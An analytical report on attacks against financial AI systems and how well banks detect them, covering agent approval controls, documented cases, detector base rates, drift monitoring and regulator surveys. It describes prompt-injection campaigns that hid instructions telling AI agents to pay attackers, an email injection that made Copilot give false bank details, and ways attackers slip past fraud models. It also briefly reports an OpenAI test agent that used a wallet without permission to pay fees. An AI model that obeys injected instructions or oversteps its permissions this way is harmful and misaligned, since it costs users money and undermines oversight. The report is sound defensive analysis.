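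The Japanese Bankers Association suggests similar controls for higher-risk uses, including minimal permissions, lists of allowed actions, logs that nobody can alter and an emergency stop. It also warns that people may not be able to control agents effectively in real time when the agents make many fast decisions. It therefore makes more sense to require human approval for a large payment to a new account than for every lookup in a customer file.

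Approval works only if the employee sees the right facts. The attacker may have influenced the agent's own summary, so the screen should instead show the account from the payment request beside the account from the supplier file. Digital signatures have a similar weakness. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed mandates authorise an agent's purchases. The signatures protect the execution of a payment but not the agent's reasoning, so a deceived agent can produce a valid payment the user never wanted.

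Too many requests for human approval make an AI agent hard to use. Jia and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall, open-source safety checks that can flag an agent's steps for human review. It flagged 158 of 311 steps in the attack cases and 80 of 416 in the legitimate ones. When flags served only as advice to the agent, 40.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent approved 50.5% of legitimate cases. If every flag stopped the agent, those figures fell to an estimated 5.6% and 26.2%. A human reviewer could do better than either fixed rule, but would have to check roughly one in five steps of ordinary work.

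Fixed limits on payments need less attention and can also help detect attacks. When the invoice agent tries to pay an account that is not in the supplier file, the payment system records a refused request. The refusal does not prove an attack, since the supplier may have changed banks or the agent may have misread a digit. But an analyst then knows which invoice to check, and any hidden line is easy to find there.

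## How often have such attacks been recorded in finance?

Nobody knows how often criminals attack financial firms' AI systems. The public evidence consists of scattered cases, and two of the best documented involved identity checks for public bodies, not banks. Such cases show what attackers have done, but their number doesn't show how common the attacks are. The strength of the evidence also varies, so it helps to grade each case:

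- a confirmed loss, where an attack succeeded and someone documented what it cost;
- a confirmed attempt, where someone found an attack on a live system or website but reported no loss;
- a demonstration, where researchers carried out the attack themselves;
- an unsupported claim, where no documented attack or measured loss stands behind a figure or warning.

Many cases come from ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE marks each case as an incident or an exercise, but some of the incidents are ordinary hacking. In December 2022, for example, someone published a malicious package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. The package copied private files from the computers that installed it. The attack reached people who build AI models, but it did not exploit how any model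 learns or processes inputs.

### Losses through identity checks

Starting in 2018, two people in China got past the face recognition system of a Shanghai tax office with a camera hijack, which gives the system a prepared picture in place of the live one. They also set up a shell company and sent invoices through the tax system to supposed clients. The whole scheme fraudulently brought in $77 million. MITRE credits the report to a security team at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company.

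In California, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained fake driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs. He then sent a selfie in the matching wig to ID.me, the company that verified claimants' identities, and its automated system accepted both the licence and the selfie. He received at least $3.4 million. ID.me and the state's employment department eventually noticed the fraud and reported it to federal authorities. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

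The California case is a borderline example of an AI-specific intrusion. The face matcher correctly matched two pictures of the same man, and the system's error was accepting a forged licence. In law, his crimes were wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, so anyone who searched court records for attacks on AI would probably miss the case.

### Attempts on live systems and websites

Some of the clearest evidence of evasion comes from a commercial detector of phishing websites, which imitate trusted brands to steal passwords. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems. In a conference talk of the same name, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) described data they had obtained from the detector, which was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone.

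The vast majority of these samples were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades. According to MITRE, attackers had altered brand logos by hand. Their pages got past the model that detects imitations of known brands, but other parts of the system flagged them. This is a confirmed attempt with no documented loss.

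Attackers have also tried to trick AI agents into paying them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on public websites. In both, attackers hid instructions in parts of a page that people don't see and manipulated search engines so that agents were more likely to find the page. In one campaign, they set up fake documentation for a software library and instructed coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. In the other, they imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat the fake site as the real one.

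Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites with 26 language models. Four models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly judged the DeBank copy legitimate, but only when they did not have the real site for comparison.

The websites are therefore confirmed attempts, while the payments in Zscaler's tests are demonstrations. Mascellino reports no victims, though a victim might easily overlook a $3 payment or take it for a normal software cost.

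### Researchers' demonstrations

In August 2024 the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a firm's emails and documents. Its researchers sent an email containing false bank details and a prompt injection. When a user asked Copilot for the bank details for a wire transfer, it gave the false ones and presented them as if they came from a reliable document. This was an exercise, so it shows that the attack was possible at the time but not that any firm lost money.

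Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports a similar exercise against the remote identity checks that banks use to open accounts. In a test environment, the biometric company iProov used widely available face-swapping tools and virtual camera software to pass "liveness" checks, which are meant to confirm that a real person is on camera. iProov works in the same market, so it has an interest in showing that such checks can fail, but the earlier fraud in Shanghai makes the threat more credible.

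Demonstrations can also leave out the hardest step of an attack. In 2021 researchers showed they could insert backdoors into the models inside Android apps, and identified 54 vulnerable apps, some for financial services. A real attacker would still have to get the altered app onto victims' phones.

### Claims and cases that don't count

Some large figures are estimates rather than measured losses. The security company Sysdig found criminals using stolen credentials to run language models on other people's cloud accounts, and estimated a worst-case cost of $46,000 a day for a single model. Another company, Oligo, found attackers exploiting exposed servers that ran AI workloads. It estimated that the compromised machines were worth nearly $1 billion, but that figure doesn't measure what the attackers took. Both cases were also mainly ordinary hacking.

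Criminals can buy a tool called ProKYC that creates false identity documents and deepfake selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE includes it in ATLAS. Its sale suggests that someone expects it to work, but doesn't show how often it does.

Vendor surveys on "AI-powered attacks" also need careful reading. They mostly count deepfakes and phishing, which are AI-enabled attacks rather than attacks on AI systems. If a bank reports fifty AI-written phishing emails, that doesn't show whether anyone attacked its fraud model.

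Other cases sound like attacks on financial AI but are not. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes malware that replaces cryptocurrency wallets in a victim's browser with fake copies. The criminals advertised an AI trading agent only to get people to install the malware.

A case from June 2026 was a failure of an AI system rather than an intrusion by an attacker. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model, which was supposed to test a cryptocurrency trading app, used someone's wallet without permission to get tokens for the fees. The tokens came from a test network and had little real value.

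### The first EU figures

Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms in the EU to report major incidents in their computer systems. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the first annual figures. Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, about 0.18 per firm covered by the law. System failures contributed to 51% of them.

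About 10% of the incidents, or some 340, were related to cybersecurity. Of these, 33% involved floods of traffic meant to make a service unavailable, and 31% involved the theft or manipulation of data, including identity theft. The figures include no count of attacks on AI systems, and the authorities mention AI only as a tool that attackers might use.

The total leaves out about 15% of the incidents firms had notified, because the final reports did not arrive in time. It also counts some events many times, since each affected firm files its own report. The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that the low share of cybersecurity incidents may reflect effective safeguards. That may be true for attacks that interrupt a service, which firms can hardly miss, but the low share is much weaker evidence of effective safeguards against attacks that leave every system running normally.

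Attacks on models are also less likely to qualify as major. Most incidents that qualified in 2025 did so because of how long they disrupted a service or how many clients and transactions they affected. A thief who gets a few dozen payments past a fraud model causes no outage and affects few customers. A large enough theft could still qualify, because financial loss is another criterion.

The reporting form itself makes attacks on models hard to count. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) sets out ten options for the attacker's technique, and none is specific to AI. For the attacks described earlier, a firm would probably choose as follows:

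| Attack | Likely choice on the form |
|---|---|
| A thief adjusts payments to evade a fraud model | Other |
| Customers corrupt training data with false disputes | Data exfiltration and manipulation |
| A supplier delivers a model with a backdoor | Supply-chain attack |
| An invoice contains an instruction to an AI agent | Social engineering, or other |

A firm that chooses "other" has to describe the technique, and it also describes the incident and its causes in free text. Supervisors could therefore find an attack on a model by reading the reports, but not by counting the incidents in each category. The thief's payments would probably be listed under the root cause "fraudulent actions", together with many frauds that didn't involve a model.

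The form also collects technical traces of a cyberattack from certain firms. The European Commission lists ten kinds, such as internet addresses, fingerprints of malicious files and records of network activity. The list covers the content of messages, so firms could report a hidden instruction in an email. It does not mention a model's scores or the sequence of inputs someone used to probe the model, which are often the only traces of evasion.

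### Why a small number of cases proves little

Suppose attackers make N attempts on financial firms' models. Firms notice a share d of them, recognise a share r of those as attacks on a model, and make public a share p of what they recognise. The expected number of public cases is then

N × d × r × p.

The number of public cases is not enough to estimate how many attacks took place. Ten cases could come from 40 attacks, if firms noticed half, recognised half of those as attacks and published all the ones they recognised. Ten could also come from 10,000 attacks, if firms noticed 10%, recognised 10% of those and published 10% of the ones they recognised.

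One explanation for the thin record is that attacks are rare because attackers have easier ways to make money. Another, which could also be true, is that most attacks go unrecorded because nobody looks for them and firms mistake the results for ordinary fraud or model error.

### Do attackers have easier means?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker chooses the cheapest way to reach a goal. Suppose a successful theft brings in $10,000. Tricking a customer by phone costs the thief $500 and works 20% of the time, for an average profit of $1,500. Working out how to evade the bank's model costs $3,000 and works 30% of the time, for an average profit of zero. A sensible thief would use the phone, even though evasion succeeds more often. If a new tool cut the cost of evasion to $1,000, its average profit would rise to $2,000 and the thief would choose evasion instead.

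Fraud cost banks $13.7 billion in 2024, according to MITRE (2026). Nobody knows how much of that sum involved fraudsters who had learned to evade a model, so the figure does not show that attackers leave models alone.

Fooling one model may also not be enough. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. An attacker has to get through all of them and does not find out immediately whether an attempt worked, which slows trial and error.

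Researchers have seldom measured the money and human effort an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. The number of queries, which researchers often use to measure the resources an attack requires, is therefore a poor guide to the time an attacker needs.

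Many published attacks rely on gradients, which show how a small change in each part of an input would alter the model's answer. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and found no evidence of a real incident that used them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, also says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade such a detector. One reason it gives is that outsiders can't normally query these systems. This reason applies less well to a bank, where every attempted payment tests the fraud model.

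A database of reported incidents also can't include attacks that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged this problem at the end of their talk, when they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### What the cases support

The attacks that have come to light are simple, as we would expect if attackers prefer easy methods. None of them needed gradients or a copy of the target model. The fraudster in California wore wigs, the phishing gangs edited logos by hand, and the websites aimed at AI agents used hidden text.

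The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues suggests that criminals rarely use the sophisticated methods found in research papers. But simple attacks on AI systems also count, and the evidence doesn't suggest that those are rare.

If firms are missing attacks, a search should find more of them. The phishing case fits this well, because the researchers found the altered logos by going through samples the detector had already processed. The California fraud also fits, since the false claims continued for more than a year. But it is weaker evidence, because long-running frauds are common where no AI is involved.

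Missed attacks would also skew the record towards those that leave easily recognised traces. An investigator can see that a man is wearing the same wig in two photographs, but can't tell from a single $290 payment that a thief chose the amount to shift an alert limit. A poisoning incident outside finance also came to light because it left an obvious trace. In 2020, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one kind of ransomware. It found that someone had submitted many near-identical samples within a short time to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, and a slower attack would not have caused that rise.

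The concentration on identity checks may have another cause, which favours the easier-means explanation. Opening an account under a false name often requires getting past a face check, whereas a thief stealing from an existing account can try to deceive its owner instead. The cases aren't enough to distinguish between these two causes, but they are much stronger evidence that attackers use simple methods than that attacks on financial models are rare.

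## How accurate must a detector be before a bank can use it?

Manipulated payments are probably a tiny share of the payments a bank handles, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day and attackers have manipulated 100 of them. The 100 is an assumption, since the real number is unknown. If a detector catches 90% of the manipulated payments and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, it produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are real attacks, is 90/10,089, or about 0.9%. Analysts would review about 112 alerts for each attack they found.

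Catching all 100 attacks would raise the precision only to 1.0%. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 90/999,900 (about 0.009%), or one false alert for every 11,000 harmless payments.

In general, if a share π of payments are manipulated, and the detector catches a share t of those and flags a share α of harmless payments, then

precision = tπ / [tπ + α(1 − π)].

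To reach a precision of q, the bank needs a false positive rate of

α = tπ(1 − q) / [q(1 − π)].

If attacks are ten times rarer, the false positive rate must also be about ten times lower:

| Manipulated payments per million | Precision if α is 1% | α needed for half the alerts to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| 1 | 0.009% | 0.00009% |

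The base-rate fallacy is judging a test without considering how rare the condition is. Stefan Axelsson applied this idea to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that it is still unclear how low a false alarm rate has to be.

Too many false alerts can also make analysts less careful. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric, 2026) reports interviews with six practitioners at banks and consultancies about AI security tools. One said that people stop paying attention to a model when they can't explain its alerts.

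The bank can improve precision by screening only the payments most likely to be manipulated. Suppose only 20,000 of the million payments go to new payees, but these include all 100 manipulated ones. If the detector screens only those payments, it gives 90 true alerts and 199 false ones, a precision of 31%. In practice the false positive rate may be higher for these payments, because first payments to a new payee are often unusual.

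### Grouping alerts by account

Suppose the million payments come from 200,000 accounts that make five payments each, and that attackers control 20 of these accounts. The bank could open a case only when the detector flags several payments from the same account. If the detector's errors are independent, the results are:

| Flags needed to open a case | Attacked accounts caught | Honest accounts flagged | Precision |
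|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 9,801 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20 of 20 | 196 | 9% |
| 3 | 19.8 of 20 on average | 2 | 91% |

Merging each account's alerts, as in the first row, hardly reduces the work, but requiring three flags makes an otherwise unusable detector look excellent.

However, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer who has just gone abroad may trigger a flag with every payment. If one honest account in 1,000 has a day like that, the bank gets about 200 more false cases, and the precision of the three-flag rule falls from 91% to about 9%. An attacker can also avoid the rule by spreading the 100 payments over 100 accounts, but must then control more accounts.

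### When a detector pays for itself

A detector is worth using if the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of running it, reviewing its alerts and delaying honest customers. Write A for the number of manipulated payments a day and H for the number of harmless ones. Let L be the average loss prevented per attack caught, r the cost of reviewing an alert, h the cost of delaying an honest customer and K the daily running cost. The detector pays if

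tAL > r(tA + αH) + hαH + K.

L should include only losses that the bank's other controls would not have prevented. If the alert comes after the money has gone, L may be close to zero.

Suppose L is $500, r is $5, h is $2 and the running cost is negligible. The detector in the first example prevents losses of $45,000 a day but costs about $70,400. It would break even at a false positive rate of about 0.64%, even though its precision would be only 1.4%, meaning nearly 99% of its alerts would be false. But at six minutes an alert, the bank would need about 81 full-time analysts to review them, and it may not be able to hire that many.

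*A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) instead adds the operating cost of detection to the damage from missed attacks. Choosing the detector with the lowest total gives the same answer as the rule above if the operating cost includes delays to customers. The survey notes that this may require estimating how common unknown attacks are.

A bank can measure some of the inputs but not others:

| Input | Can the bank find it out? |
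|---|---|
| Harmless payments, H | Yes, because nearly all payments are harmless |
| Cost of a review, r | Yes, by timing analysts |
| False positive rate, α | Mostly, by running the detector on live payments without acting on its alerts |
| Cost of a delay, h | Roughly, from complaints and abandoned purchases |
| Loss prevented, L | Roughly, from frauds that customers later report |
| Share of attacks caught, t | Only for staged attacks and known past ones |
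| Manipulated payments, A | No |

Small samples make t uncertain even for known attacks. If a detector catches nine out of ten attacks, the 95% confidence interval for t runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Checking random payments is a poor way to estimate A, since analysts would find, on average, only one of the 100 attacks for every 10,000 payments they investigated.

The bank can, however, calculate how many attacks there must be for the detector to pay for itself. In the example, there must be more than about 157 manipulated payments a day. If the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, 16 would be enough. The bank then only has to judge whether the real number is likely to be higher than this.

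### Attack or drift?

A bank could also look for attacks by checking whether its data have changed, but the data also change when nobody is attacking. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, the same behaviours become more or less common, as when more customers shop at night. In concept drift, the behaviours themselves change, so the same data can mean something different. For example, thieves might start making ordinary-looking grocery purchases, which would make such purchases more likely to be fraud. Concept drift can make a model wrong without visibly changing the overall data.

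Solozobov illustrated this with 590,540 online payments made over 182 days. Three monitors tracked the model's scores, inputs and uncertainty, without using fraud labels. When Solozobov added random noise to three input fields, the monitors' combined reading changed noticeably in all five 30-day periods. In another test, Solozobov left the inputs alone but relabelled frauds as genuine until the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%. The reading did not change in any period, which was certain in advance because the monitors do not use labels. A bank that relies on such monitors would also miss such relabelling.

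Labels would eventually reveal the problem, but Solozobov says a full set takes 120 to 180 days to arrive in payment systems and 12 to 36 months for loan defaults. At 100 manipulated payments a day, 12,000 to 18,000 could go through before the payment labels were complete.

A bank can estimate the final number of frauds from early disputes. If 40% of disputes usually arrive within two weeks, and 60 have arrived by then, the bank can expect about 150 in total. This works only if customers keep reporting at the same speed. If the bank adds a "report fraud" button to its app, disputes may arrive sooner and look like an increase in fraud.

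Honest customers can also change their behavior in ways that look like fraud. When a bank launches instant payments, many customers may send larger amounts to new payees in the same week. Such drift often affects many unconnected customers and follows a known event, such as a holiday or a product launch. An attack is more likely to involve a few linked accounts or amounts just below a limit. These clues can help an analyst, but they aren't conclusive, and a careful attacker could wait for a holiday, when honest customers' behavior also changes.

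Drift also makes a detector's false positive rate unstable. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) tested detectors on data that included about 153,000 accounts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. They set a standard model to flag 5% of legitimate accounts, but under drift it flagged 89% to 100%. Their own detector stayed close to 5%. It compares each account with the accounts it deals with, and natural drift tends to change both together.

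Their detector also ranked simulated attackers well above legitimate accounts, and it needed no fraud labels. But a stable 5% false positive rate would still be too high for the bank with 200,000 accounts. If the detector caught all 20 attacked accounts, it would also flag about 10,000 legitimate ones.

### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). They divide a field, such as the payment amount, into groups and compare each group's share of current records with its share in a reference period. If qⱼ is the reference share of group j and Pⱼ its current share, then

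PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ).

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule of thumb for the population stability index. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial one.

Suppose the amounts of a bank's payments change as follows:

| Amount | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
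|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| $50 to $200 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over $200 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The PSI is 0.063, so the rule reports no substantial change, although the share of payments over $200 has risen by half.

If an attacker moved 100 payments in a million from the lowest group to the highest, the PSI would be about 0.00000007. The attacker would have to move about 127,000 payments for the PSI to reach 0.1. The PSI can help a bank decide when to review or rebuild a model, but it can't detect a small, targeted attack.

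A more sensitive test would not solve this problem, because with 100,000 records it would raise alarms over changes that make no practical difference. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with that many customers, in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15%, while the PSI is only 0.0001.

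The rule of thumb for the PSI also doesn't account for the number of records and groups, both of which affect how large the PSI gets by chance. The PSI becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period but not in the other, and it doesn't show why the data changed.

A bank that checks only the final score can miss changes in individual fields, because those changes can offset each other. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) describes a simulation in which applicants were grouped by number of credit enquiries, and one group's share rose from 15% to 50%. By the formula above, that field has a PSI of about 0.78, but the PSI for the applicants' risk groups stayed below 0.1. A bank should therefore check the individual fields as well as the score. Even then, it could miss a change in how fields combine, because the PSI measures one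 field at a time.

### Why laboratory scores transfer poorly

Laboratory tests usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real payments do. When Fursov and colleagues tested their detector, for example, half the purchase histories were manipulated. Suppose the detector misclassified 3% of the manipulated histories and 3% of the genuine ones, roughly in line with their better results. In the test, 97% of its alerts would be correct. With 100 attacks among a million cases, the same detector would give 97 true alerts and about 30,000 false ones, so about 0.3% of its alerts would be correct.

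There are also few public financial datasets, and most have obvious limitations. Of the four in *FraudBench*, one is simulated, one has anonymised fields and one records loan defaults instead of fraud. Zeng and colleagues note in their survey of attacks on financial AI that researchers often can't reproduce each other's results because the data are proprietary.

Even a large dataset may contain few frauds. The anonymised dataset in *FraudBench* has 284,807 card payments, of which only 0.17% are fraudulent. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data and kept a fifth of that for testing, which leaves about ten frauds in the test set. Before any attack, the neural network's average score over three runs was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so a difference of 0.1 between two defences on this dataset could easily be due to chance.

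A test's design can also change which model looks best. *FraudBench* ranked a neural network as more robust than a tree-based model under one attack on online payments, but the order reversed when the researchers removed altered records that broke the data's rules.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tables of data, in finance and other fields. All 53 measured how often the attack succeeded, but only 19 tested it against any defence. Only one, on network intrusions, used a detector of manipulated inputs. Twelve studies relied on a single dataset, and one measured success by how much money a bank lost. The review left out papers mainly about defences, so it does not show how many detectors researchers have tested elsewhere.

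Simulated attackers may be stronger or weaker than real ones. Many experiments give the attacker a large set of payments labelled as genuine or fraudulent, which Lunghi and colleagues say is hard to obtain. They point out that an attacker who imitates normal payments needs only genuine examples, which are easier to find because most payments are genuine. A detector that catches an attacker who relies on labelled payments may miss one who imitates normal payments.

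Testing on real attacks would avoid this problem, but banks' fraud records rarely show which thieves set out to fool the model. Missing labels also distort the results. If nobody reports a manipulated payment, the bank will count a correct alert about it as a false one. If the detector also misses the payment, the bank will not count it as an attack, and the detector will seem to catch a larger share of attacks than it does.

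### Tests under realistic financial conditions

A limited search found no published study that tested an attack detector on a financial firm's live model against real attackers. Banks may have run such tests without publishing them.

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) describes an attack on a fraud detection system in real use. The researchers assumed that the attacker had the training data. They used that data to build a substitute model, then altered records to fool it. Of the altered records, 13.6% also fooled the real system. This is evidence that such attacks can work outside the laboratory, but it does not show whether a detector would have noticed them or how many false alerts it would have raised.

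Related research on AI security tools has a similar gap. Karaosman and colleagues screened 330 publications and found 12 relevant studies of AI for threat intelligence in finance. Only one reported a pilot or operational deployment, and few of the 12 reported how much work the tools created for analysts.

Other studies used real financial records but simulated the attacks. The experiments by Paladini and colleagues on transfers from an Italian bank are among the most informative because they also measured how the defence affected honest customers. The defence increased false positives by 13% to 83%, which would add about 1,300 to 8,300 false alerts a day at a bank that already had 9,999.

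## What do surveys show firms doing?

Surveys by financial regulators are the main evidence on how many firms try to detect attacks on their AI systems. The claim that few do comes mainly from a French survey published in February 2026. Regulators elsewhere mostly published figures on general security measures or on how worried firms were, which reveal little about detection.

### France: detection near the bottom of the list

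France's financial markets regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), sent a questionnaire to 80 firms it supervises, a sample it describes as representative. Sixty-nine answered: 36 investment service providers (banks and investment firms that advise clients, handle their orders or manage their portfolios), 21 fund managers, five crowdfunding platforms, four market infrastructures such as trading platforms, and three crypto-asset firms. According to the AMF's *The Use of AI by Financial Market Participants in France* (2026), 54% of respondents already had AI in live use, and another 36% were developing or testing it.

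The questionnaire covered the security measures that firms apply to their AI. The AMF published a rough order of the answers but no percentages. The most common answer was human review of a model's results, and firms also often cited processes that protect data integrity. They "rarely mentioned" two more complex measures, voting mechanisms and the detection of AI-specific intrusions, though the order doesn't show which of the two was rarer.

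"Rarely" could mean two firms or ten, which would be 3% or 16% of the roughly 62 firms, out of 69, that had AI in use or in development. If three of the 69 reported detection, that would be 4%, and if the 69 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for all such French firms would run from about 1% to 12%. Another eleven firms did not reply. Even if all eleven had such detection, adding them to the three would give 14 of 80 firms, or 18%.

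The closest published percentage is about what firms put in their internal AI policies. The AMF reports 8% for security risks from the use of AI, but does not say whether that is 8% of firms or 8% of all the topics they named.

The French report defines the detection of AI-specific intrusions broadly, as the use of AI or traditional methods to detect and log abnormal behaviour aimed at AI systems, including manipulated inputs, sabotage of data or models, evasion and unauthorised access. Under that definition, a firm whose security operations centre monitors logins to the server that runs its models could fairly have claimed to detect such intrusions. Many large firms presumably have such monitoring. Either they read the term more narrowly than the regulator defined it, or the people who filled in the questionnaire didn't know what the security team monitors.

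Some of the popular measures also overlap with detection. The AMF describes data integrity processes that look for missing or anomalous values and trace where data came from and how they have changed, partly to prevent manipulation. A bank that searches its training data for outliers and keeps provenance records has part of what it needs to detect poisoning, but may have reported this only as data integrity.

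Human review can catch some attacks too. An employee who compares an AI agent's payment request with the supplier file might notice that a hidden instruction has changed the account number. But they would probably not notice a thief using $290 payments to slowly shift an alert limit, because each payment looks normal.

Voting mechanisms, which combine several models' outputs into one decision, resemble the disagreement check described earlier, but they help detect attacks only if the firm records each model's vote.

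The AMF has since planned a survey that bears more directly on security. It announced in *Cyber resilience* that from July 2026 it would ask firms what measures they had taken or planned against risks specifically related to AI models, and that it would publish the results in the autumn. The new survey covers fund managers, crowdfunding platforms and crypto-asset firms, which made up only 29 of the 69 firms in the first one. The AMF says it wants to learn how far firms have built these risks into their cyber risk management, including how they find and fix vulnerabilities. The announcement mainly concerns AI models that help attackers find software flaws, so the answers may reveal more about defences against AI-enabled attacks than about detecting attacks on models.

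### Luxembourg: most AI users report some measure

Luxembourg's central bank (BCL) and financial supervisor (CSSF) published much more precise figures in the BCL's *Thematic review on the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They surveyed 537 institutions between June and August 2024, and 461 answered. Of these, 57% were fund managers, 22% banks, 16% investment firms, and 5% payment and e-money institutions.

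Only the 231 institutions that were using or trying AI, or planned to within a year, answered the detailed questions. One question was whether they had taken security measures against AI-specific vulnerabilities and attacks, such as data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. 54% said they had, 16% said they had not, 24% said such measures were not applicable, and 6% didn't know.

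Among those with concrete uses (AI in production or development), 75% had taken measures, 12% had not, 10% chose "not applicable" and 3% didn't know. If these percentages count institutions, about 97 of the 129 with concrete uses had taken measures, compared with about 28 of the 102 still experimenting.

About 125 institutions answered yes, which is 27% of all survey participants, 54% of those using or trying AI, and 71% of those that considered the question applicable. The 27% figure is misleading because it counts institutions with no AI as unprotected. The 71% figure may be too high, since some firms could have called the measures not applicable by mistake. An experiment with no real customers or data may not need them, but a model in production can be attacked.

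None of these figures measures detection. A bank could answer yes because it restricts who can edit its training data, because it hired a contractor to attack its chatbot before launch, or because it watches for suspicious sequences of queries. The first is prevention, the second is testing, and only the third could reveal an attack under way. If every firm with a detector answered yes, the 54% is an upper limit on the share that have one.

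The Luxembourg and French results could therefore both be correct, for example if most of the measures in Luxembourg were access controls, tests and rules for staff.

Security measures of this broad kind have become more common. An earlier survey, run from October 2021 to January 2022, covered only banks, payment institutions and e-money institutions. Close to 50% of its respondents reported measures against AI vulnerabilities, compared with 66% of the same types of institution in 2024.

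Performance monitoring is the most widespread practice that resembles detection. In 2024 firms actively monitored model performance in 56% of the AI uses they described, and most of the unmonitored uses involved generative AI. The BCL's figure for machine learning at banks, payment institutions and e-money institutions is 88%, excluding answers of "not applicable" and "don't know". Such monitoring could reveal an availability attack but would probably miss a targeted attack or a backdoor.

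Firms in Luxembourg named data quality most often as a challenge with AI (58%), followed by data protection, data governance and then cybersecurity. Among payment institutions, cybersecurity was the most common answer, named by eight of the 12 that responded.

### The EU survey asked about security measures

In the summer of 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and some national regulators surveyed securities firms across Europe. Linklaters' *EU securities authority launches AI survey* reported when the survey opened that it included AI-specific security measures. Harneys' *CySEC highlights ESMA’s survey on AI adoption in the Securities Sector* (2025) also lists security among the survey's topics.

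However, ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a presentation of the findings, gives no figures on those measures. It reports only concern, with 46% of firms seeing cyber risks as a challenge in using AI. That percentage is probably of 342 firms, not all 728 respondents, because the presentation gives 342 as the base for another percentage in the same set of results. The presentation also does not separate attacks on AI systems from other cyber risks.

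Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the 728 survey responses, or 44%, while Germany supplied ten. At least 63% of respondents had fewer than 50 employees. Participation was voluntary, and ESMA warned that the results were not necessarily representative of EU securities firms (Chmiel, 2026, *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*).

The EU and French surveys are also not independent. The AMF helped develop the European questionnaires and ran its own survey as part of the same project. ESMA counts 68 responses from France and the French report has 69, so most of these are probably the same firms giving the same answers. If ESMA published a Europe-wide figure for intrusion detection, the French firms would make up about 9% of its respondents.

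### The UK and worldwide surveys mostly measure concern

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth joint survey on AI in October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies took part. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire.

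More than half of respondents (57%) judged that the danger of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats on a large scale was already high or severe, and 80% expected it to reach that level within one to three years. Respondents also considered greater cyber risk the most significant danger to the financial system from widespread use of AI. These questions cover criminals who use AI to attack ordinary software, so a bank could rate the risk as severe without having thought about attacks on its own models.

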